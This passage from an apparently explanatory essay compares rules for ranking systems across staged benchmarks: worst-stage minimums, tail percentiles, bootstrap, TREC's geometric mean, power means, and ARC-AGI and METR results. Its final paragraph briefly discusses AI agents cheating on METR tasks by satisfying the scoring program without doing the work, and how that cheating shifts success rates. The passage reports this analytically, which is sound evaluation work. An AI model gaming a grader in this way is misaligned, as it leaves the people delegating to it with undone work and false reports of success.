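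A perfect relationship of this kind would make the choice of rule irrelevant. Suppose that a system's score on stage 1 determines its score on every stage, so that $s(i,k) = f_k(s(i,1))$, where each $f_k$ is strictly increasing. Then

$$W(i) = \min_k f_k(s(i,1)),$$

which also increases with $s(i,1)$, because the minimum of increasing functions is increasing. The worst-stage rule, the last-stage rule and the mean would all rank systems as stage 1 does, even if stage 2 were the hardest. The later stages would show how far scores fall, but they wouldn't help anyone choose between systems.

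Scores on real test stages are not perfectly correlated, and different systems can lead on different stages even when the correlation is strong. In the binary task of ROBUST-MIS, the ten teams' mean Dice scores on stages 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.98, but fisensee led on stage 1 and haoyun led on stage 3. For the 5th percentiles, the correlation between the same two stages is only about 0.7, so performance on familiar data is a weaker predictor of a system's bad cases than of its average.

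Weak entries can also make a correlation look more useful than it is. For the five leading segmentation teams in EndoCV2021, the correlation between Dice scores on the base set and on the narrow-band images is about −0.2. Including three weaker teams from the supplement raises it to about 0.5. The higher figure mainly reflects that weak systems score poorly on both sets, which is little help in choosing among the leaders.

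Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise together with irrelevant features can be enough to turn the correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data negative. Intuitively, a model can fit wrong labels by relying on irrelevant details, which may change in a new setting. Errors in training labels, as well as in test labels, can therefore affect a staged ranking.

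The benchmarks themselves may also be too easy. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. This shortcut raises accuracy when the animals appear on their usual backgrounds but fails when a cow is on a beach. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes shortcuts harmful. If so, the strong correlation between accuracy before and after a shift results from how researchers chose the test sets, and they shouldn't expect it to hold in a clinic where a shortcut fails. The later stages of a staged benchmark might likewise change the background only slightly, so a classifier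 that relies on it would still score well.

Harmful shifts in a test set can go unnoticed when they are mixed with harmless ones. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding test examples on which models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse. The method found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test set. The search could turn up a few examples by chance, so the stronger evidence is the size of the subsets and the recognisable features their images share. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, to avoid confusing shortcuts with cases that are simply hard.

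The worst-stage rule doesn't help when a system fails on only some of the cases in a stage. If the best systems on stage 1 fail on a third of the patients in stage 3 but do very well on the rest, their stage 3 averages may still be the highest. A within-stage tail score would probably expose the failure, but organisers who suspect a particular shortcut can do better by making the affected cases a separate stage, because they would then know why the scores fall there.

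### Checks before choosing a rule

Organisers can test how well their shift order matches the difficulty order with little more than the table of stage scores. They can start by counting the systems whose scores never rise from one stage to the next. In the binary task of ROBUST-MIS, nine of the ten teams meet this condition by mean Dice score, but only six do by 5th percentile. Both counts are high, since three scores in random order would fall at both steps only one time in six. But all ten teams were tested on the same images, and a single hard stage lowers every score, so the nine teams' results are much weaker evidence about the next set of patients than nine independent experiments would be.

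A table of each system's weakest stage shows which stage determines its score. If stage 2 is the weakest for every system, the worst-stage ranking is just the ranking on stage 2, and the organisers should describe it that way. In the EndoCV2021 detection task, for example, all four teams did worst on video from Alexandria. The worst-stage rule is hardest to interpret when systems have different weakest stages.

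The test stages in PACS, a standard benchmark of art, cartoons, photographs and sketches, are not ordered by difficulty. Researchers train on three kinds of image and test on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives results for ten methods, of which five do worst on cartoons and five on sketches. GMoE has the best average, 87.3%, but scores only 76.7% on sketches, its weakest kind. SAGM has a lower average, 86.4%, but the best minimum, 80.7% on cartoons. SAGM's weakest kind is uncertain, because its score on sketches is only 0.3 points higher and varies by about 3 points between runs. GMoE's is clear, because its next-lowest score is 7 points higher.

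Page's trend test, named after the educational psychologist Ellis Page, puts a number on the overall order. For each system, the organisers rank the stages from 1 for the highest score to $K$ for the lowest, and add up the ranks for each stage to get $R_k$. The test statistic is

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k R_k.$$

With $n$ systems and three stages, $L$ reaches its maximum of $14n$ when every system's scores fall at every step. If the order of each system's scores is random, $L$ has a mean of $12n$ and a variance of $2n$.

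For the 5th percentiles in the binary task, $L$ is 135.5, against 120 expected by chance and a maximum of 140. That is about 3.5 standard deviations above chance, a highly significant downward trend in scores. The last-stage and worst-stage rules still pick different winners from these scores, so a significant trend doesn't guarantee that the two rules agree.

The test also treats the systems as independent, which they aren't when they are all tested on the same images. Organisers who want to draw conclusions about new patients could average each system's scores by patient and use Jonckheere's test, which is a test for a trend across separate groups in a given order. ROBUST-MIS had only four patients in stage 2, so even this approach would have had little power to detect a trend.

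None of these checks explains why a stage is hard. For that, organisers can train a reference system on data from each stage and test it on other patients from the same stage. Let $r_k$ be its score on stage $k$. The fall in system $i$'s score from stage 1 to stage $k$ then splits into two parts:

$$s(i,1) - s(i,k) = \underbrace{(r_1 - r_k)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\big[(r_k - s(i,k)) - (r_1 - s(i,1))\big]}_{\text{shift}}.$$

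The first part, difficulty, is how much harder the stage is for a reference system that has trained on such data. The second, shift, is how much further system $i$ falls behind that reference. Suppose that, in the example with invented systems A, B and C, the reference scores on stages 1, 2 and 3 are 0.93, 0.90 and 0.78. From stage 1 to stage 3, A loses 0.32, of which 0.15 is difficulty and 0.17 is shift. C loses only 0.13, less than the 0.15 expected from difficulty alone. But from stage 1 to stage 2, C loses 0.21, of which 0.03 is difficulty and 0.18 is shift. C therefore handles the most distant stage well but has a weakness on the middle one, which the last-stage rule would miss.

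The reference must use the same architecture and a similar amount of training data on every stage, or the split between difficulty and shift will partly reflect those differences. Each stage needs enough labelled patients for training as well as testing. Random labelling errors lower the reference's score too, so they count mostly as difficulty. But if the annotators of one stage consistently draw their outlines too wide, the reference learns to do the same, and the other systems' losses count as shift. An organiser who finds a large shift on one stage should therefore have a second annotator relabel some of its cases before blaming the loss on the change of hospital.

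## How much of a worst-case ranking is noise, and do softer rules help?

Even with careful labels, a stage score is an estimate, because a different sample of patients from the same hospital would give a slightly different number. Ranking by the mean partly cancels the errors across stages. The worst-stage rule uses only the lowest score, which is often the lowest partly because of bad luck.

### Why the lowest score is too low

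Suppose a system is equally good on every stage, with a true score of $\mu$, and each measured stage score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then the lowest score falls below the truth on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_k s(i,k)\right] = \mu - c_K\,\sigma, \qquad c_2 = 0.56, \quad c_3 = 0.85, \quad c_5 = 1.16.$$

With two stages, the lower score is the average of the two scores minus half the distance between them. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so the expected distance is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \cdot \sqrt{2/\pi} = 1.13\,\sigma$. Half of that is $0.56\,\sigma$, which gives the constant for two stages.

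Suppose each stage has 100 cases that a system either passes or fails, and the true pass rate is 0.70 at every stage. Then $\sigma = \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100} = 0.046$, and the expected lowest score is 0.661 with three stages and 0.647 with five. Organisers who add two stages to next year's edition will probably see lower worst-stage scores even if every system is as good as before.

The bias is much smaller for a system with one clearly weak stage, because luck rarely changes which of its stages comes out lowest. This can reverse the order of two systems:

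| System | True scores | True minimum | Expected measured minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.661 |
| Uneven | 0.90, 0.80, 0.69 | 0.69 | **0.689** |

People adopt the worst-stage rule to reward consistency. Here the steady system has the better worst stage, but the rule would still rank the uneven one first about 69% of the time if the two systems' errors were independent.

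Adding cases reduces the bias slowly, because the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The two expected minimums become equal at about 1,500 cases per stage, which is more than most medical challenges can collect.

Organisers could try to remove the bias by splitting each stage's cases in two, using one half to find a system's weakest stage and the other half to score the system on that stage. The steady system would then score 0.70 on average, as it should. But with only 50 cases per stage to find the weakest one, the organisers would pick the wrong stage for the uneven system about one time in ten and score it on a stage where it does much better. This would raise its expected score to about 0.70 as well, so the two systems would be roughly equally likely to rank higher.

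### Low percentiles and repeated patients

Tail scores are noisier than averages because few cases determine them. In a sample of 450 independent frames, about the size of stage 2 in ROBUST-MIS, we would expect 22 or 23 to score below the true 5th percentile, but the number could easily be 14 or 31. A 95% confidence interval for the percentile therefore runs from roughly the 14th-lowest score to the 32nd-lowest, and those two scores can be far apart among a system's failures.

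Frames from the same operation aren't independent, which makes the real uncertainty larger. If a stage has $n$ frames, with $m$ from each patient, and two frames of the same patient have a correlation of $\rho$, the average over the stage is only as precise as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1, a modest guess for surgical video. The 450 frames from four operations are then worth about 37 independent frames, and the roughly 2,200 frames of stage 3, from ten operations, are worth about 96. Annotating more frames of the same four patients could never raise the first figure above 40. Spreading the 450 frames over twelve patients would raise it to about 97, as much as stage 3 offers with five times the annotation work.

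A bootstrap has to reflect how the organisers obtained the data, which was patients first and then frames. Each resample should therefore draw whole patients, with all their frames, and use the same draw to score every system. If a patient appears in more than one stage, the resample should draw that patient for all those stages together. The ROBUST-MIS bootstrap resampled single frames instead, so it probably understated the uncertainty.

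Resampling by patient can't make up for having too few patients, though. With four patients, there are only 35 different resamples, and any one patient is missing from about a third of the draws, so the resulting confidence interval deserves little trust.

The bootstrap also repeats the minimum's downward bias. If a system scores exactly 0.70 on all three 100-case stages, the lowest of its three scores in each resample averages about 0.66, because resampling adds new noise to scores that already contain some. Resampled rankings help show how secure a system's rank is, but the average resampled minimum is a worse estimate of the true minimum than the measured minimum.

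### Search engines and their worst topics

Researchers who evaluate search engines faced the same problem two decades ago. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of workshops at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests systems on topics, written descriptions of what someone wants to find. For each topic, a system returns a ranked list of documents and gets a score called average precision, which is high if the relevant documents are near the top. A system's overall score is usually the mean of its average precision over all topics.

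From 2003 to 2005, TREC ran a Robust track that focused on topics where systems did badly. Ellen Voorhees of NIST explained that users remember "abject failures" and may stop using a system after relatively few of them, but that these failures barely affect an average over topics. Topics correspond to the cases of a medical challenge, so the track's measures are similar to the within-stage tail score, not the worst-stage score.

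*Overview of TREC 2004* (Voorhees, 2004) reports that the 2003 track produced strong evidence that tuning for the average mainly improves the topics that already work well, sometimes at the expense of the bad ones. The track also introduced two measures that emphasised failures. One was based on whether a system placed at least one relevant document in its first ten results, and the other, called area, was based on the system's results for its worst topics.

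Voorhees (2004), in *Measuring ineffectiveness*, found both measures less stable than the traditional ones, with a margin of error that was large relative to the differences between systems. A topic that goes badly has a low score by definition, so real differences between systems on that topic are hard to tell from noise.

Such a measure can contain little information. The following year, one commercial search engine found a relevant document in the first ten results for 46 of 49 new topics, as its developer reported in NIST's *Proceedings* (2004). Its 6% failure rate comes from only three topics and is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 17%. Buckley and Voorhees (2000) had already warned in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability* that comparisons using only the first ten documents need many more than 50 queries, unless the difference between the methods is very large.

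For 2004, the organisers enlarged the test to 250 topics, and 14 groups submitted 110 runs. The larger test needed little extra judging because 200 of the topics came from earlier years and already had relevance judgments. Fifty of these had been marked as difficult. Each had a low median score but at least one unusually high score, so the organisers knew that a good system could handle it. Organisers of staged benchmarks could use the same criterion, since a case that every system fails can't help to rank them.

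With so many topics, Voorhees could also check how stable each measure was. She tried a third measure, the geometric mean of the topic scores (the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ scores), in place of the usual mean. Raising a topic from 0.01 to 0.02 then helps as much as raising another from 0.40 to 0.80. The analysis suggested that this measure gives suitable weight to bad topics and is more stable than the other two for the same number of topics. For 2005, when the track had only 50 topics, NIST's *TREC 2005 Robust Track Guidelines* (2005) dropped the two older measures for that reason and made the geometric mean the official one.

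The geometric mean is steadier because it uses every topic, but this also makes it a much milder rule than a minimum. Low scores still lower it noticeably. One University of Massachusetts run in NIST's *Robust track results* has an ordinary mean of 0.2159 and a geometric mean of 0.1354, more than a third lower.

Segmentation needs more caution, because Dice scores of exactly 0 are common and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Organisers would have to replace zeros with a small positive number, and the result depends heavily on which number they choose. If a system scores 0.90 on 95 frames and 0 on five, its geometric mean is 0.72 when they replace the zeros with 0.01, but 0.51 when they use 0.00001.

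### Rebuilding the ROBUST-MIS entries

A bootstrap over test cases doesn't measure whether a method would do equally well if someone else built and trained it. Reinke, Grab and Maier-Hein (2023), in *Challenge Results Are Not Reproducible*, tested this for the multi-instance task of ROBUST-MIS. They rebuilt all seven entries from the teams' written descriptions and ranked them again on stage 3. Where a description left two options equally likely, they trained both and kept the one that did better on validation data.

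The rebuilt entries produced a new winner in both the accuracy ranking and the robustness ranking, which uses the 5th percentile. Reinke and colleagues measured agreement between the original and rebuilt rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.59 for accuracy and 0.40 for robustness. Reinke and colleagues don't name the teams, but readers can identify them from the original scores.

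| Team | Original 5th percentile | Rebuilt 5th percentile | Original rank | Rebuilt rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| www | 0.31 | 0.04 | 1 | 3 |
| Uniandes | 0.26 | 0.28 | 2 | 1 |
| SQUASH | 0.22 | 0.00 | 3 | 4 |
| CASIA_SRL | 0.19 | 0.00 | 4 | 4 |
| fisensee | 0.17 | 0.11 | 5 | 2 |
| caresyntax | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6 | 4 |
| VIE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6 | 4 |

The average change in the robustness ranking is 1.6 places, against one place in the accuracy ranking. (The text of the study gives 1.3 for robustness, apparently because its table lists fisensee's rise from fifth to second as a fall of one place.)

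These changes don't measure noise alone. Reinke and colleagues mainly blame incomplete descriptions, and for one team they couldn't identify the basic network architecture. Random variation in training probably contributed too, and they studied only one challenge. Still, the 5th percentile magnifies small differences in how teams build their systems, because it drops to 0 once a system fails completely on more than 5% of frames. A team that picks its final model for high sensitivity may avoid that drop, and many of the descriptions didn't say how the team chose its model.

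This would have been hard to predict from the bootstrap. Over 1,000 resamples of the original entries' results, $\tau$ averaged 1.00 for accuracy and 0.85 for robustness. The median for robustness was 0.98, so a minority of resamples must have produced very different orders. The robustness ranking looked more stable for the rebuilt entries, with an average $\tau$ of 0.97. But four of the seven tied at zero, and systems that fail so often will tie in nearly every resample. A high bootstrap average can therefore mean that the score no longer separates the entries.

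### A leaderboard without a clear top three

Leaders can be hard to separate even when the ranking uses averages. In *Auditing Significance, Metric Choice, and Demographic Fairness in Medical AI Challenges*, Lubonja, Bassi and colleagues (2025) compared 19 segmentation methods on TotalSegmentator, a public collection of body scans. They used RankInsight, a software toolkit for checking medical leaderboards, and compared every pair with a Wilcoxon test, the same kind of test that ROBUST-MIS used for accuracy. Nineteen methods make 171 pairs, so some would differ significantly by luck alone. To prevent this, they used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests.

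Nearly all the methods based on nnU-Net, the winner of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, clearly beat the methods from other families. Ten comparisons between nnU-Net methods were inconclusive, including some among the top three, so Lubonja and colleagues could not name a definitive top three. A table of average scores would still have shown a first, second and third place. A worst-stage ranking usually uses fewer cases than an average over the whole test set, so its top places should be even harder to separate.

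Lubonja and colleagues also discarded missing predictions, whereas ROBUST-MIS scored them as 0. Discarding them is a poor choice for any worst-case ranking, because a system that crashes on its hardest cases would look better than one that returns bad outlines for them.

RankInsight also searches combinations of sex, race and other attributes for the largest performance gap between two groups of patients. The largest of many noisy gaps is biased upwards, for the same reason that the lowest of many noisy scores is biased downwards. The toolkit requires at least 40 samples per group, which is sensible but not enough. If a system's true success rate is 85% in each of two groups of 40 patients, the measured rates will still differ by more than 0.10, the example threshold for flagging a gap, about one time in six. With dozens of pairs to search, at least one such gap is likely even if the system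 performs equally well for every group.

### What softer rules gain

The simplest remedy is more test data from the conditions where systems do worst. ROBUST-MIS put most of its test frames in stage 3, which suits a last-stage rule. Under a worst-stage rule, moving cases from the early stages to the last one can make the problem worse. If the organisers divide 300 cases into stages of 50, 50 and 200 instead of three stages of 100, the steady system's expected minimum drops from 0.661 to 0.653, because a bad result on one of the small stages becomes more likely. Larger late stages help most when nearly all systems do worst there and the earlier stages don't shrink.

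Bootstrap rank intervals show how far to trust the ranking without changing the rule. The organisers resample the patients many times, rank the systems on each resample, and report the range of ranks that covers 95% of the resamples for each system. If two systems' intervals overlap heavily, the organisers can split the prize between them or test both on more patients.

Within a stage, organisers can use a less extreme percentile or average a share of the worst cases. The table gives each option's standard error as a multiple of the standard error of the mean, assuming a large stage with independent, normally distributed case results.

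| Share of worst cases | Percentile at that share | Average of all cases below it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A 5th percentile therefore needs about four and a half times as many cases as a mean for the same precision. With Dice scores it usually needs more, because the scores of the bad cases vary widely. Using a larger share of the cases reduces the noise, but averaging the worst 5% instead of taking the 5th percentile doesn't.

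The tail average has a different advantage in that it reflects how bad the bad cases are. Two systems that fail completely on 6% and 20% of frames both have a 5th percentile of 0, but if they score 0.80 on all their other frames, their averages over the worst quarter are 0.61 and 0.16. Averaging over the worst quarter would have helped separate the four binary entries that tied at 0.00 in ROBUST-MIS, while averaging over the worst 5% would not, since every frame in that share was a failure. The wider average also makes a sudden drop to zero less likely when a team retrains its system.

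Between stages, a family of formulas called power means connects the ordinary mean with the minimum:

$$M_p(i) = \left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} s(i,k)^p \right)^{1/p}.$$

This is the ordinary mean when $p = 1$, the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, the harmonic mean that DCASE uses when $p = -1$, and the minimum as $p$ goes to minus infinity. The invented systems A, B and C show how the ranking changes as $p$ decreases.

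| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ($p = 1$) | **0.790** | 0.760 | 0.757 |
| Geometric mean | **0.777** | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | **0.763** | 0.757 | 0.747 |
| Power mean ($p = -5$) | 0.710 | **0.752** | 0.730 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | **0.70** | 0.66 |

B overtakes A at an exponent of about −1.5, and C overtakes A at about −2.7. The harmonic and geometric means rank these systems in the same order as the ordinary mean, so neither penalises A's 0.60 on stage 3 enough to change the winner.

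With an exponent of −5, the formula behaves like an average when a system's stage scores are close together and more like a minimum when one is far below the rest. This helps because the minimum is most biased when scores are close. For the steady system with 100 cases per stage, using the formula instead of the minimum reduces the bias from 0.039 to about 0.006 and the standard error from 0.034 to 0.026.

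However, the power mean doesn't restore the ranking by true minimum. Applied to the true scores, it gives the uneven system 0.77 and the steady one 0.70, because it includes the uneven system's much better results on the first two stages. Many organisers would accept that, since the systems differ by only 0.01 on the weakest stage. But a softer rule is unsuitable for someone with a firm requirement for every stage.

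Power means also respect dominance when all scores are positive, since raising any stage score raises the result. They avoid giving the weakest stage absolute priority, a feature of leximin that economists criticise. They still need scores that mean the same thing on every stage. There is no obvious reason to prefer an exponent of −5 to −3 or −10, so organisers should fix the exponent before they see the entries and report whether nearby values change the winner.

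### Clearing a bar on every stage

A hospital or regulator may only need to know whether a system's true score is above some bar, such as a pass rate of 0.60, on every stage, rather than how it ranks against other systems. Checking that the lowest measured score exceeds 0.60 isn't enough, because a system whose true score is exactly 0.60 on one stage and much higher on the others would pass about half the time.

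Statisticians use an intersection-union test for such claims. The evaluator tests each stage separately at the 5% level against the hypothesis that the true score there is at or below the bar, and accepts the claim only if every one of these tests rejects its hypothesis. Three tests might seem to call for a Bonferroni correction, as in the RankInsight audit, but none is necessary. If the claim is false, there is some stage $j$ on which the true score is at or below the bar, and

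$$P(\text{all stages reject}) \le P(\text{stage } j \text{ rejects}) \le 0.05.$$

The argument works for any number of stages, even if their results aren't independent. Adding stages doesn't require a correction, because a system has to succeed on every stage and so gets no extra chances. A correction is necessary when one lucky result among many is enough to support a claim.

The drawback is that good systems often fail. With 100 independent pass-or-fail cases and a bar of 0.60, a system must pass at least 69 cases on each stage. A system with a true pass rate of 0.70 does so on one stage about 63% of the time, but on all three only about 25%. With 400 cases per stage, its chance of passing all three rises to about 98%.

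The same reasoning gives a safe lower bound for the true minimum. The evaluator calculates a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound for each stage and takes the lowest. If a system scores 0.70 on all three stages with 100 cases each, this bound is about 0.62. Unlike the measured minimum, it reflects the uncertainty, and a buyer can compare it directly with a requirement.

When a stage has many frames per patient, the tests have to treat patients as the independent units, which can leave too few units to establish the claim. Stage 2 of ROBUST-MIS, for example, has only four patients. A simple sign test, which only counts how many patients are above the bar, could not reach the 5% level there, because the p-value would be 1/16, or 0.0625, even if a system cleared the bar on all four.

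## Should AI capability evaluations rank by the worst stage?

The organisers of a segmentation challenge hand out the training data, so they can choose test stages that lie further and further from it. Outsiders who test general AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, can't do the same, because the developers rarely disclose what they trained on. The best-known ordered tests for these systems follow intended difficulty instead:

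- METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents mainly on software work, orders its tasks by how long they take a human expert. The tasks described in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) range from one second to 16 hours.
- FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, has four tiers, with research-level problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on that tier, according to OpenAI.
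- ARC-AGI, from the ARC Prize Foundation, has three versions. In the first two, a system works out the rule behind a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The third consists of small games without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

A low score on the last stage of such a test shows that the stage is hard for the system, but not that the system performs poorly on unfamiliar data. A ten-hour programming task may resemble thousands of examples in the training data, while a two-minute puzzle may resemble none.

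ARC Prize comes closest to controlling familiarity, because it keeps its test tasks secret in all three versions. However, to test companies' models, it has to send the tasks to their servers, and it acknowledges that some may leak over time. Comparing scores on public and secret tasks doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity either, because the public tasks are easier than the secret test tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and harder in ARC-AGI-3.

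### The rule applied to ARC-AGI

ARC Prize publishes each system's three scores side by side without combining them. Anyone who wants to combine them has to check the test conditions first. The summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* gives Claude Opus 5 scores of 97.5%, 90.4% and 30.16%, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that these come from two reasoning settings. The 90.4%, on ARC-AGI-2, is from the highest setting, which ARC Prize didn't test on ARC-AGI-3. The setting that scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

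The harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back, makes a much larger difference. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness adds features that the model's developer designed, such as preserving the model's hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score is 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

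The next table uses only the Standard harness. ARC Prize introduced the other harness with Astra in September 2026, so the July and August scores should be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Each system's weakest stage is in bold.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5 | 95.0 | **62.7** | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 88.3 | **30.2** | 72.0 |
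| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5 | 92.5 | **7.8** | 65.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 87.5 | 67.1 | **2.1** | 52.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87.2 | 52.6 | **0.3** | 46.7 |

(Except for Opus 5, the first two columns may come from a different reasoning setting than the third, or from a sister model. The gaps are so wide that this is unlikely to change any system's weakest stage.)

ARC-AGI-3 scores alone determine the worst-stage ranking. Ranking by the mean happens to give the same order, but ranking by ARC-AGI-2 alone would put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Opus 5.

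With the Provider Adapter, Astra's weakest stage is ARC-AGI-2. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed six systems that did worst on that stage, all of which scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Rank by last stage | Rank by worst stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | 100.00 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 | 95.0 | 99.95 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2 | 99.09 | 3 | 3 (tie) |
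| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 97.72 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 97.46 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.2 | 96.37 | 6 | 3 (tie) |

The list doesn't include the harness, though GPT-6's 99.95% can't come from the Standard one. The two rules rank these systems differently here because the newest version is no longer the hardest for them. GPT-6.1 Sol comes last of the six on ARC-AGI-3 but ties for third by its lowest score. All of these places are uncertain. If the secret part of ARC-AGI-2 has about as many tasks as the public part (120), the 0.8-point gap between GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 amounts to one task. ARC Prize also reports single runs rather than averages, so a second run could easily change the order.

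### From the floor to the ceiling in half a year

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored close to zero. GPT-5.4 was first with 0.3%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.2% each and Grok 4.20 with 0.0%, according to a copy of the early leaderboard on the website Elektrine. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In a set of 50 games, each game would be worth two points, so GPT-5.5's lead of 0.25 points would equal an eighth of one game. If the two models were ranked by their lowest score across the three versions of ARC-AGI, that lead would decide their order, whatever they scored on the other two versions.

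The problem also affects systems that score near zero. In November's list, Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3 and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 2.55%. The worst-stage rule ranks Haiku higher, although Inkling leads by 7.5 points on ARC-AGI-1 and by 20 points on ARC-AGI-2. Economists criticise leximin for this absolute priority for the weakest stage, which here lets a lead of 0.27 points from single runs decide the order.

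The scores then rose quickly, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in early July to 30.2% for Opus 5 two weeks later and 62.7% for Astra in September. Before this rise, the lowest score would have been a poor guide to progress. The best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025). GPT-5.6 later scored 92.5% on the same test, but its lowest score across the three versions was still only 7.8%. Someone who tracked only the lowest score would have missed most of that improvement and then seen an eightfold jump in two months.

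Comparing scores across the three versions is also questionable. ARC-AGI-1 counts solved tasks, and the two people who tried its original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player acts compared with a human baseline, so a player can finish a game and still lose points for wasted moves. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. A score of 60% would therefore be above the average tester's score on ARC-AGI-3 but far below both testers' scores on ARC-AGI-1.

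Missing scores also complicate the ranking. ARC Prize lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 98.5% and 93.3%, with no result on ARC-AGI-3. If the minimum covers only the available scores, Opus 5.5 ranks sixth, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. If a missing score counts as 0, it ranks last. ROBUST-MIS could fairly count a missing result as 0 because the team's own software had failed to produce it. Here, the evaluator may have run short of time, as it did with Opus 5 at the highest setting, so the only fair option is to leave the system unranked.

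### How far a system gets at a fixed success rate

METR avoids the floor by fixing a success rate and measuring how long a task a system can manage at that rate. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. For OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, it was around 110 minutes.

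To estimate it, METR runs a system about eight times on each task and fits a curve for the probability of success against the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

At $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for a success rate $q$ gives the horizon at that rate:

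$$h_q = h \cdot 2^{-\ln\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}.$$

METR also publishes the 80% horizon, which can rank systems differently. For example, a hypothetical system F with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6 would rank above a system G with 8 hours and a slope of 1.2 on the 50% horizon, but below it on the 80% horizon.

| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
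| F | **10 hours** | 2.0 hours | 3 minutes |
| G | 8 hours | **3.6 hours** | **34 minutes** |

F can sometimes finish longer tasks, but G is better for anyone who needs dependable results. The last column depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, and an evaluator would need many runs on short tasks to check it.

If METR instead sorted its tasks into stages by length and took the lowest score, nearly every system would do worst on the longest tasks. Most systems would tie near zero until one began to succeed, as happened on ARC-AGI-3. The time horizon separates weak systems by their results on short tasks and strong ones by their results on long tasks. It also stays fairly stable when the tasks change. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 systems on a new set of tasks, and the results were generally within the earlier confidence intervals. By contrast, adding a much harder stage to a worst-stage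 ranking would have lowered every score.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks, and in May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more. A single horizon also doesn't show differences between kinds of work. METR has estimated separate horizons for areas such as self-driving and computer use, though from weaker data. An evaluator could use a system's shortest horizon across such areas as a worst-case measure. It would be in minutes, which are at least meaningful in every area, unlike a percentage on three unrelated puzzle sets.

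METR's value for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how it scores cheating, such as satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at four-hour tasks. Twelve succeed without cheating, four succeed by cheating and four fail. The success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Only the last option puts the 80% horizon at four hours. Someone who wants to delegate work should count cheating as failure, since the work isn't done. Someone worried about what the agent could achieve should look at the cheating separately, because finding the loophole may itself take skill.

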